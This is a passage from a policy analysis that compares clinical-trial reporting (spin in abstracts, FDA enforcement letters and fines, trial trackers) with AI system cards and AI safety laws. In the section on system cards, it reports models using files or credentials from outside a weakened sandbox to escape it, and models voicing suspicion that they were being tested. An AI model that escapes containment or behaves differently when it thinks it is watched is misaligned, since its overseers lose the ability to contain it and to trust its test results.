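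Boutron's team tested this in a randomised experiment called SPIIN. They took abstracts that contained spin, all from cancer trials that had failed on their main outcome, and rewrote each one without the spin. They assigned 300 clinicians who did cancer research to read one abstract each, 150 with spin and 150 without, and to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10.

*'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 review, reports that readers of the abstracts with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points lower for rigour and were more interested in reading the full article. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but still formed a better opinion of the drug.

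The effect is modest, and its confidence interval extends almost to zero. The experiment also measured opinions straight after reading, not prescriptions. But these readers were specialists, who should be the hardest to mislead. In 2019 Boutron, Haneef and colleagues ran three similar online trials with 900 patients and carers, using news stories about treatments. Those who read the versions with spin rated the treatment's likelihood of helping about two points higher, on a scale of the same length. The effect sizes are not strictly comparable because the texts differed from those in the first experiment, but patients and carers are closer to the audience for a public AI summary.

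Journalists often repeat spin from the researchers' own account. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) examined 70 press releases about randomised trials and found spin in 33 of them (47 per cent). The best predictor of spin in a press release was spin in the conclusion of the article's abstract. A system card plays a similar part for AI, since reporters and company announcements draw on its opening pages.

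### Why US regulators did not require written summaries

The 2007 law directed HHS to require two written summaries of each trial, one technical and one in plain language for patients, but only if HHS decided that sponsors could include them "without being misleading or promotional".

HHS read that condition strictly and would require summaries only if sponsors could consistently write ones that were neither misleading nor promotional. NIH's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Submission* (2014), the proposed version of the rule, listed the question among 16 key issues. The department doubted that a short account of one trial could give a patient enough context. It also noted that a trial may have many outcomes and side effects, so anyone summarising it has to choose which to mention.

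Some commenters on the proposal also doubted that sponsors could write accurate, neutral summaries, and one estimated that a plain-language version would add four hours to each submission. Others called the technical summary redundant because the same results would be in the tables. Supporters replied that a plain-language summary would help members of the public, who might find a technical one hard to understand. Several people suggested safeguards, such as official templates, peer review or independent medical writers. But nobody answered the department's request for a way to find out whether sponsors could write such summaries reliably.

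In the Final Rule, HHS declined to require either summary until someone had done that research. It was particularly worried that companies might use the summaries to promote medicines for unapproved uses. Instead, it let sponsors post the consent form that participants sign, which explains a trial's purpose and risks, but not its results, in ordinary language. It also said it would look for automated ways to produce neutral summaries.

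The studies of spin support this caution. If researchers put spin in two thirds of the abstracts that journals had reviewed, sponsors would be unlikely to do better in texts that nobody had reviewed. But because companies still issue press releases, the decision may leave a patient who cannot read the tables with only the company's version. HHS was less protective of readers elsewhere in the same rule, where it required sponsors to post their protocols and rejected the objection that these would confuse the public.

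HHS could leave out written summaries of trial results because it already had the tables. American AI laws require written summaries but no tables, and nobody had to decide first whether companies could write these summaries without misleading people. Dropping the summaries from the AI laws would leave the public with neither, so the American clinical trial precedent is better read as a reason to require data as well.

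### Conclusions in system cards

Readers can check a conclusion in a system card by asking what threshold the developer used, what numbers it gave, and whether they would reach the same conclusion from those numbers. The four conclusions below, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, date from the second half of 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI rates a model's biological danger as High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and as Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Both models beat the threshold on three of the four High tests, so OpenAI treated them as High. The threshold on the virology test was 31 per cent, based on the scores of 36 experts, and OpenAI used the harder answer format that SecureBio recommends. Both models failed the test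 about laboratory protocols, where Sol scored 44 per cent against a threshold of 54.

OpenAI had three tests for the Critical level. It ran two, on protein binding and DNA design, and reported results below the threshold on both. It skipped the third because one more result could not change the outcome under its majority rule. That reasoning is correct, and a reader can follow it from the thresholds to the conclusion.

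OpenAI's conclusion on AI self-improvement is weaker. OpenAI said it based its verdicts on "the capabilities testing results described below", including the verdict that both models were below High in AI self-improvement. Further down, it disclosed that it had not run any self-improvement tests, because Sol performed much like the July version on several general tests. The inference is reasonable for a small update, but someone who read only the verdict would think OpenAI had tested for this ability.

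Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a similar verdict on AI research. Mowshowitz quotes the company as believing that its internal use of the model does not double its overall rate of AI progress. METR's estimate for the newer internal model was 1.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), and 32 of 100 re-runs of its analysis gave 2 or more. These results do not refute Anthropic's claim, but since the two models are close in ability, "probably not, though we cannot rule it out" would have been a fairer summary.

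The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. In the filing, it said it had met the threshold, because its policy applies when it observes or expects a set degree of acceleration, and it expected that degree from future models. The two statements are compatible because the card's claim was about the current model, but the less reassuring one was in the filing for investors.

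Anthropic also called the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations "low". According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 21 per cent.

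Anthropic had also described the risk as "low" for Mythos 5.1, although the escape rate has since fallen to about a seventh of what it was. It had moved from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It makes sense not to tie the word to one score, because the overall risk also depends on monitoring and security. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Still, readers cannot tell what escape rate, if any, would have led Anthropic to call the risk "moderate".

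| Conclusion | Evidence | Threshold | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna are below Critical in biology | Below the threshold on both tests run; third test skipped | A number for each test, and a majority rule | Yes, if the thresholds are sound |
| OpenAI: both are below High in AI self-improvement | No tests of this ability; general scores similar to July's | Defined, but not tested | Plausible, but the wording implies tests |
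| Anthropic: using Mythos 5.2 does not double AI progress | METR's estimate of 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) for a newer model | 2 | Uncertain |
| Anthropic: risk of unsafe behaviour is low | Escapes in 3.1% of scenarios; more suspicion of tests | No number for "low" | Impossible to check |

Both companies also publish conclusions they would presumably rather avoid. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released with that rating. Four conclusions are too few to show how common spin is in system cards. Measuring that would take something like Boutron's method, with two people independently grading every conclusion in a large set of cards against the same written criteria.

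### Rules for wording

OpenAI's majority rule shows how a company can state in advance what would change its verdict. If the models had beaten the thresholds on both the protein and DNA tests, a reader could have objected to any verdict short of Critical. Anthropic gave a looser version for Claude Opus 5.5, explaining that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2, the company's higher category for biological and chemical weapons. This implies that a model that overcame those weaknesses might belong in CB-2. Anthropic could turn the explanation into a rule by publishing a list of the weaknesses with a test for each.

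Companies should sometimes change their rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. A summary could print the old and new thresholds side by side and give the model's result against both, much as the trial registry keeps earlier versions of an entry.

Putting a table next to the verdict would also help, because many readers stop at the verdict. It would not stop companies from using spin, since journal articles have tables and their abstracts still contain spin. In OpenAI's case, a row reading "not run" beside the self-improvement verdict would have corrected the impression immediately.

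The third remedy is to give certain phrases a fixed meaning. In European medicine leaflets, a "very common" side effect affects at least 1 person in 10, and a "common" one affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. A fixed phrase should appear with its number, because words alone can still mislead. When Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told heart patients about a side effect that occurs in 2.5 per cent of people, those who read that it was "common" put the risk at 34 per cent on average, while those who saw the figure put it at 8 per cent.

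Medical researchers have a suitable rule for tests in which a company hopes to find no effect. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. They set a margin beforehand and claim success only if the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of it. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could write "below the threshold" only if the top of the interval was below it, and "above the threshold" only if the bottom was above it. If the interval included the threshold, the developer would have to write "we could not tell".

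Under this rule Northfield, the invented AI developer, would have to write "we could not tell" about its biology study, because the interval of 0.75 to 4.5 includes the threshold of 2. METR's estimate of 1.88 would get the same phrase. Northfield's staff survey on the pace of research, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.9, would count as below the threshold. The rule would also give developers a reason to run larger studies, since a small study would rarely produce an interval narrow enough for the reassuring phrase.

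The rule has weaknesses. The interval reflects only chance variation, so a developer that used poor prompts could get a precise score that was far too low. The threshold also needs a justification. In the review of HIV trials, all the researchers set their margins in advance, but most did not explain how they chose them. A judgement such as "low" risk combines many kinds of evidence, so no single interval can settle it. A developer could instead state the probability it has in mind, such as less than 1 in 1,000 per year. The number would be rough, but outsiders could dispute it.

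## Penalties and how often they are used

Reporting rules, including those on wording, do little if companies can safely ignore them. The FDA can fine a trial sponsor more than $15,000 a day for failing to report results, but its public list of enforcement actions showed no fines as of July 2026.

### From a first letter to a fine

When a trial seems to be missing results, the FDA usually starts by sending the sponsor a letter, called a preliminary notice or pre-notice, asking it to correct the problem within 30 days. According to the FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*, staff then check the trial again. If they find a violation, the law requires the agency to send a formal notice of noncompliance. The FDA publishes this notice, and the sponsor gets another 30 days to correct the violation.

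The next step is a fine, which Congress capped at $10,000 a day in 2007. Inflation adjustments have since raised the cap to $15,107, according to the eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*. That figure still stands because the government cancelled the 2026 adjustment, according to Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The FDA can seek up to that amount for the violation itself, and up to the same amount again for each day it continues after the 30 days. In guidance from 2020, the FDA said it "generally intends to seek" fines if a sponsor has done nothing by the end of the 30 days, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff.

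The NIH can also withhold grant money from researchers who have not reported their trials. FDA slides list court injunctions and criminal prosecution as options for the most serious cases.

### Eight formal notices

As of 24 April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). Only 15 of the pre-notices on the agency's list date from before 2020. The list has none between March 2016 and February 2020, although the Final Rule took effect during that period.

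A long time often passes between the pre-notice and the formal notice. The table combines the FDA's list of pre-notices with its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and fines, and covers the seven formal notices that have a date on that page.

| Recipient | Pre-notice | Formal notice | Months between | FDA's response letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 | December 2021 |
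| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 | May 2022 |
| An academic investigator | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 | December 2021 |
| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 | August 2022 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 | November 2023 |
| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 | September 2025 |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 | None by July 2026 |

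The FDA says it gives sponsors time if they are working promptly on the missing results. That is reasonable for a small company where only one employee knows how to fill in the form. But these seven sponsors had not fixed the problem, and the agency still took almost nine months or longer to send the next letter.

The lack of fines is partly because the letters have worked. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021), the first three recipients of a formal notice all reported their results within a month, so the daily fines never began. Mezzion may be a harder case, because in July 2026, six months after its notice, either its results were still missing or the FDA had not finished checking them.

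### What sponsors do after a letter

Pre-notices also seem to prompt reporting. Ramachandran and colleagues used freedom of information requests to get all 58 that the FDA sent from 2013 to April 2021. Of these, 57 concerned missing results, and by August 2021 more than 90 per cent of the recipients had submitted them. Those that did took a median of about three weeks.

Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, gave a similar figure two years later in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*, writing that sponsors had resolved the problem in more than 90 per cent of over 100 cases. He had a reason to present his agency's work well, while Ramachandran and colleagues were arguing that it should do much more, so their agreement on this point is fairly convincing.

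Neither figure has a comparison group. Some sponsors would have reported anyway, and the FDA chooses whom to write to and may favor companies that are easy to reach. When a company no longer exists, the agency can close the case without getting any results. Still, three weeks is short compared with delays that had often lasted years, and so many sponsors are unlikely to have been about to report.

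The short response time also means that most of these sponsors already had the data. Their reasons for not reporting are less clear. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner in early 2026, said that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about the FDA, think that this happens in a few cases but that most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about whose job it is to report. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with trial staff that also found confusion to be the main obstacle. Staff are unlikely to tell an interviewer that they hid a bad result, so the interviews cannot rule out Makary's explanation. A letter helps in either case, because it serves as both a reminder and a warning.

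### Grants from the NIH

The NIH can penalize researchers without a hearing or appeal by denying them new grants. In 2022 the inspector general of HHS, the department's internal watchdog, audited all 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had reported results on time for 35 trials, late for 12 and never for 25, according to Endpoints News' *HHS inspector general*. The auditors found that the NIH had taken little action and had kept giving new grants to researchers who had not reported the results of earlier trials.

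The NIH was also slow to report its own trials and is the responsible party for many with missing results. Ramachandran and colleagues found that by April 2021 the FDA had not sent a pre-notice to the NIH or any other federal agency. The FDA and the NIH are both part of HHS, which may make the FDA reluctant to threaten the NIH.

The auditors told the NIH to improve its procedures and take action against those who do not report, according to Hogan Lovells' *OIG audit finds lack of compliance with ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*. Since then, the NIH has sent more than 300 letters about possible violations to institutions that hold its grants, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. That is more than the FDA has sent since 2013, though the strength of the threat depends on how willing the NIH is to stop a grant.

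The NIH now marks some registry entries. When the FDA sent its first formal notice, to Acceleron, the NIH added the words "FDAAA 801 Violation" to the trial's entry. The plaintiffs in *Seife v. HHS* wanted this kind of public notice for every trial with missing results. But the NIH waits for a formal notice from the FDA before marking an entry, so the FDA's eight notices can produce at most eight marked entries.

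### The FDA's refusal to promise fines

In February 2023 Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to enforce the law more strictly. It asked the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, follow up on them more firmly, fine sponsors that still did not comply, and publish every pre-notice. The FDA had sent fewer than 250 pre-notices in its whole history. Christopher Morten, one of the petitioners' lawyers, had worked on the 2021 count with Ramachandran and Ross.

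The FDA (2024) agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused the other requests. It would not commit to a number because it sets priorities by risk to public health and must weigh this work against its other duties. Staff also have to check each trial by hand. Software can flag trials that look overdue but cannot reliably determine whether the law covers them, because coverage may depend on confidential documents in a company's application.

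On fines, the FDA relied first on *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court case that generally leaves enforcement decisions to agencies. It also said it prefers to avoid fines because imposing one could take years and cost more than the fine itself. The FDA must prove the violation, find witnesses and go through a hearing before an administrative judge. The sponsor can then appeal to a board within HHS and after that to a federal court.

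Cost is a good reason not to fine every sponsor, but a weaker reason never to fine any. The FDA could choose a sponsor whose guilt was obvious, and one successful case would show others that it was prepared to impose fines. The agency also argued that its inspections, of which it had carried out more than 430 by October 2023, had found few violations. But inspectors visit sponsors in person, and by the FDA's own account most of those with a problem fix it quickly, so the findings are weak evidence about uninspected sponsors.

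UAEM called the formal notices "highly successful", much as Califf did. The FDA concluded that its approach was effective and that it did not need fines, while UAEM concluded that the agency should send far more letters. UAEM has the better argument on the number of letters, because the 90 per cent response rate, though impressive, came from writing to only a small fraction of the sponsors with missing results. The case for fines is less certain, because no one knows whether sponsors would keep answering letters if the agency sent thousands and never fined anyone.

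### The messages of March 2026

The FDA tried something closer to UAEM's approach on 30 March 2026. It sent reminders, which are one step below a pre-notice, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to be missing results or had not passed the National Library of Medicine's review. The number of recipients was more than nine times the number of pre-notices the FDA had sent in 12 years.

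In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) also found that 29.6 per cent of the studies that were past their deadline and "highly likely" to fall under the reporting law had no results on the registry. An outside estimate from January 2021, which Ramachandran and colleagues cite, was just over 30 per cent.

King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the FDA did not disclose which years the figure covers or how the trials were divided between drugs and devices. Without the years, readers cannot tell whether reporting is getting better or worse. The words "highly likely" also mean that the agency estimated which trials the law covers instead of checking each by hand.

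Some recipients may not have broken the law. Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* says that the messages seem to have gone to some sponsors with valid certificates of delay and to others whose results were still under review. This claim ran against Citeline's commercial interest, since it gave potential customers less reason to worry. But the 29.6 per cent leaves out sponsors that reported late, so the share that missed their deadline is higher.

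Makary has since left office, according to Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, but some enforcement has continued. In October 2026 the FDA sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex for failing to report results, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. Russo calls them noncompliance letters, which could mean pre-notices or formal notices. If they were formal, they would bring the total number of formal notices to at least ten.

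The most useful follow-up would be to count how many of the 3,000 trials had results posted after the messages. If sponsors responded to a mass reminder nearly as often as they had to individual pre-notices, a cheap annual email could achieve most of what the pre-notices do. If they ignored it, they probably responded to the earlier letters because they sensed that someone at the FDA was looking at their trial in particular.

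### Fines under the AI laws

California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Kumayama, Levi and colleagues in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's yearly audits could reveal violations that officials would otherwise miss.

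Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, so the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself. A developer that sent its full report to the AI Office but published a poor summary might not have breached the Act.

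California's law has no equivalent of the pre-notice. The attorney general can write to a company before suing it, but the law doesn't require a letter, a deadline for replying or a public list of recipients. Judging by the FDA's record, that is a mistake, since letters have brought in nearly all the results that enforcement has produced. Letters would also be easier to send to AI developers than to trial sponsors. The FDA has to choose among thousands of trials, but only a handful of companies train models above California's computing threshold, and an official could check each company's website on the day it releases a model.

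Such a letter would work best when a document is missing, but much of the attorney general's work may concern developers that publish everything on time and are accused by critics of not doing what they promised.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 was against OpenAI, which released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning that it could contribute to serious cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

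These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about when the framework requires them. The Midas Project said a high rating for cybersecurity is enough. OpenAI said the model must also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

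OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report, where it wrote that the extra safeguards apply when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the original text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

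The second disagreement was over whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that no definitive test existed and based its finding on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on its internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked the ability.

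The Midas Project is right that proxy tests cannot prove this, but SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, not to provide proof. If the framework left the decision to the company's experts, their judgement might be enough even if it was wrong. OpenAI's position on the wording is weaker. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the side that wrote it, and the state could ask for the same treatment here, since developers would otherwise do better to write vague frameworks than clear ones. But a framework is not a contract, and a judge might be reluctant to fine a company for breaking a promise it had not clearly made.

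The good-faith exception might not help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements about risk, while the Midas Project mainly accused the company of not doing what its framework required.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Companies choose their own safety plans and can change them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on consumer protection and nuisance law, so a ruling may not settle what the framework required in February.

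A trial sponsor's missed deadline is much easier to prove, because the registry records the primary completion date and the date the sponsor submitted its results, and an official can count the days between them. One duty in the AI laws, to publish the summaries by the day of release, is nearly as easy to check.

### A summary 90 days late

Suppose that Northfield, the invented AI developer, releases a model on 1 March and publishes its assessment summaries on 30 May, 90 days late. In California, if the late report counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $1 million, however long the delay. Nolan writes that fines could run into millions, depending on the violation's severity and duration, so the state might argue that there were several violations.

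If California used the FDA's daily fine instead, and Northfield received a formal notice on 1 March, the company would have 30 days to publish without paying anything. It would then owe $15,107 for each of the remaining 60 days, plus $15,107 for the violation itself, for a total of $921,527. If officials first had to send a pre-notice, the daily fines would begin after 60 days, and Northfield would owe $468,317.

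| Days late | Daily fine, formal notice on the first day | Daily fine, pre-notice first | Maximum for one violation in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 90 | $921,527 | $468,317 | $1,000,000 |
| 365 | $5,075,952 | $4,622,742 | $1,000,000 |

The daily fine gives Northfield a reason to publish on day 91 instead of day 92. With only a fixed maximum, once Northfield is late, nothing but the judge's view of the delay, and perhaps bad publicity, would push it to publish sooner. A company with an alarming result might decide it was worth paying $1 million never to publish it.

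The cap has the advantage in the first three months, which probably matter most for an AI model. Trial results stay useful for as long as doctors prescribe the drug, but people start using a new model on the day it comes out, and the company may replace it within months. The table also favors the daily fine by assuming that officials send each letter on the first possible day. The FDA's shortest gap between a pre-notice and a formal notice was nearly nine months. At that speed, Northfield would publish its summary 90 days late and pay nothing.

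Neither amount would worry a large company. If Northfield has an annual revenue of $10 billion, it takes in $1 million in less than an hour. A legislature could combine the best parts of the three systems by charging a daily fine that starts on the release date and grows with revenue, as the EU's maximum does. At 1 per cent of an average day's revenue, Northfield would owe about $274,000 a day, or nearly $25 million after 90 days, unless it published the document, which it should already have written.

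A daily fine suits a missing document because the violation has a clear beginning and end. It would not suit a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the parties may argue for years over whether there was a violation. By the end, a company could owe a very large sum even if it had misread its own framework in good faith. A capped fine that a judge can adjust is fairer in those cases.

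## Outside groups that track reporting

Officials can write to a sponsor or fine it only after somebody notices that its results are missing. The FDA does not publish a running count of late trials, so researchers at the University of Oxford started one in early 2018. Their website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, uses only public registry data. They also run a similar site for European trials.

### How the US tracker works

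The software downloads data from ClinicalTrials.gov and works out which trials the law covers. Registry staff know this but do not publish it, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, by the Oxford team that runs the site, so the software infers it from public fields such as the trial's phase and the type of product. When the answer depends on a confidential fact, such as whether the trial is part of a company's application to the FDA, the team leaves the trial out to avoid wrongly accusing a sponsor.

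The software then sets a due date one year after the primary completion date and waits another 30 days, in case the registry is slow to post the results. If the sponsor has certified a delay, the software allows two more years, the longest extension possible. It counts a trial as reported if the sponsor has submitted results, even if the National Library of Medicine is still reviewing them. It does not count a journal article, because the law requires results on the registry.

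Suppose Ashdown, the invented antidepressant company, examined its last participant for the main outcome on 30 June 2024 and has neither reported results nor certified a delay. Its results are due on 30 June 2025. After 30 July, the tracker lists the trial as overdue under Ashdown's name and adds $11,569 a day in possible fines, the maximum daily fine when the site launched. The total reaches about $1.8 million by the end of December. This assumes that the FDA sent a notice the day after the deadline, which is far faster than it has ever acted. The home page shows the total for all sponsors beside the amount the government has collected, which is zero.

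A sponsor may appear on the list while its trial is still running if it forgot to update its registry entry. The team defends this by pointing out that the law makes sponsors responsible for their entries and counts the deadline from the expected completion date when there is no actual completion date.

### The European tracker

The EU Trials Tracker covers the older European register, where sponsors had to post results for nearly all drug trials since 2004. Phase 1 trials are exempt unless they belong to a plan for testing a medicine in children. Because the rule has so few exceptions, the tracker needs only a trial's end date and any link to results to check whether the sponsor complied. The Bennett Institute treats results as due one year after the latest end date in any country's entry, plus four weeks for the regulator to publish them.

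But the European register's end dates are much worse. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* that, of the 11,531 trials every participating country had marked as finished, 3,392 (29 per cent) had no end date. The team could not tell whether results from those trials were due, so it left them out.

Leaving out trials with no completion date made European reporting look better than it was. Only 22 per cent of the otherwise eligible trials without a date had results, compared with 49.5 per cent of the trials in the main count. Nine in ten trials with a date had ended more than a year earlier. If the same was true of those without one, the overall reporting rate was at most about 42 per cent. A sponsor that left the date blank, on purpose or not, therefore kept the trial off the list of late trials.

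The tracker now labels such entries "inconsistent data". Brexit created another gap. The register froze the entries of British trials still running at the end of 2020, so those that took place only in the UK will never show an end date there.

### Rates by type of sponsor

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the first full American count, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, in the *Lancet* in 2020. Of the 316,342 trials on the registry in September 2019, they found 4,209 with results due under the Final Rule. Sponsors had reported results for 41 per cent of these on time, and for 64 per cent either on time or late. The table adds the breakdown from the University of Oxford's (2020) summary of the study, and the European figures for January 2018.

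| | US trials reported within a year | EU trials reported at any time |
|---|---|---|
| All due trials | 41% of 4,209 | 50% of 7,274 |
| Company sponsors | 50% | 68% |
| Universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors | 34% | 11% |
| US government sponsors | 31% | Not applicable |
| Sponsors with the most trials | 66% | 78% |
| Sponsors with the fewest trials | 21% | 18% |

The two columns measure different things, so they cannot show whether Europe or America did better. In both, sponsors with many trials reported far more often than those with few, which fits the view that most missing results come from a lack of staff and procedures. It is harder to explain that way why overdue American trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company ran them than if a university did. Some of those companies may have closed or dropped the product, and others may have preferred to keep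 the results private.

### Newer counts

Both trackers still run. The American site was using data from 3 November 2026, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, and the European site was using data from May 2026.

The American tracker, however, was not updated from February 2024 until March 2025. The Bennett Institute's *The FDAAA TrialsTracker is Back Online!* (2025) explains that some of the software had gone out of date and the grant that would have paid for maintenance had run out. ClinicalTrials.gov had also moved to a new website, which broke the program that checked for results under review. Until the repair, the main public check on a federal law depended on whether a few university programmers had time to spare. The repaired version gets information on results under review through an official data feed.

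The newest overall figure for the United States comes from the FDA itself, which reported that 29.6 per cent of studies likely to be subject to mandatory reporting had no results on the registry in early 2026. That is a little better than the 36 per cent DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable because the FDA did not publish its list of trials.

The reporting rate on Europe's old trial register rose from 49.5 per cent in January 2018 to 76.5 per cent in November 2021, according to DeVito's *The EU TrialsTracker*. Sponsors now enter new trials in CTIS, the newer EU database, so the tracker follows a list that is no longer growing much. The European Medicines Agency has started publishing its own quarterly figures for CTIS. The latest show that fewer than 10 per cent of due trials lack results, according to Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple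 steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026).

That is a surprising improvement on the 42 per cent in the first CTIS study. Part of the difference probably arises because the study's team did not count 47 documents that it found to lack basic data, whereas regulators do not seem to check the contents. If the team had counted them as results, its figure could have been as low as 22 per cent. EMA, unlike outsiders, also knows which sponsors have permission to report late. Bruckner thinks this may be why a dashboard that a Polish team is building to rank sponsors in CTIS gives a different rate from EMA's. Some of the improvement may also be real, since sponsors now get several reminders.

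### Does tracking raise reporting?

There is good anecdotal evidence that the trackers help people who already want to comply. Two weeks after the American site launched, a Johns Hopkins staff member wrote that it had found a trial about to go overdue that his office would have missed. The Bennett Institute's *Our FDAAA TrialsTracker is already helping to get new trials reported!* quotes his email. The team naturally chose a flattering example, but the FDA's letters had the same effect, reminding sponsors of trials they had overlooked.

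In the United States overall, however, the share of trials reported on time stopped rising in July 2018, a few months after the tracker launched, and was still flat in September 2019. A trial that misses its deadline permanently counts against its sponsor, so this share can only change slowly. It might have fallen without the tracker, but if public rankings alone had a large effect, some sign of it should have appeared after more than a year.

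Universities' reporting later improved. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, the campaign group that petitioned the FDA in 2023, tracked trial reporting at 40 American universities. CenterWatch reports that the number of unreported trials fell from 138 in 2019 to 101 in 2021, while the number of trials counted rose from 446 to 1,516. If the counts are comparable, the unreported share fell from 31 per cent to 7 per cent. The rankings the group was publishing at the time may have helped, but the universities also had growing experience with the Final Rule and reason to worry about their NIH grants.

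The best-known success is in the UK. In October 2018, universities there had posted results for an average of 29 per cent of their due trials on the European register, and by June 2021 the average was 91 per cent. Between those dates, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held hearings on missing results, and its chair pressed universities to post theirs. TranspariMED, Bruckner's campaign group, also published reports comparing universities by name, and many universities strengthened their reporting policies.

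Comparing countries helps to separate these explanations. In May 2021, leading non-commercial sponsors in the UK had reported 94 per cent of their due trials, compared with 69 per cent in Belgium and 58 per cent in Germany. The rates in Spain, France and the Netherlands were lower still. The same tracker and European rule covered all these countries, so the tracker cannot explain the gap. Pressure from Parliament and campaigners is the more likely cause of the UK's higher rate, although other differences between the countries, such as how universities staff their trial offices, may have contributed.

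The tracker still mattered, because it gave the politicians and campaigners their numbers. The Bennett Institute's *Research Integrity Update* (2024) credits the institute's European work with prompting the British hearings. The institute has an interest in that account, but MPs probably could not have challenged a particular university without a list of its missing trials.

Some of the British improvement may also come from paperwork. The European register has no reliable way to show that a trial never started, so a sponsor can sometimes stop such a trial from counting as unreported by uploading a statement that it enrolled nobody. This correction is legitimate, but it raises the reporting rate without giving doctors new information about a drug.

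DeVito and colleagues argued that reporting would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines, so they did not expect their own website to be enough. The British case suggests that they were too pessimistic, since universities responded to public criticism from people with some power over them. A small company whose only drug had failed faced no comparable pressure.

### What a tracker needs

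A tracker needs a full list of the results that are due. Bruckner points out that if EMA had announced only how many results sponsors had published, no one could have judged compliance from that number. A regulator with 900 published results may be doing very well if 950 were due, but badly if 3,000 were.

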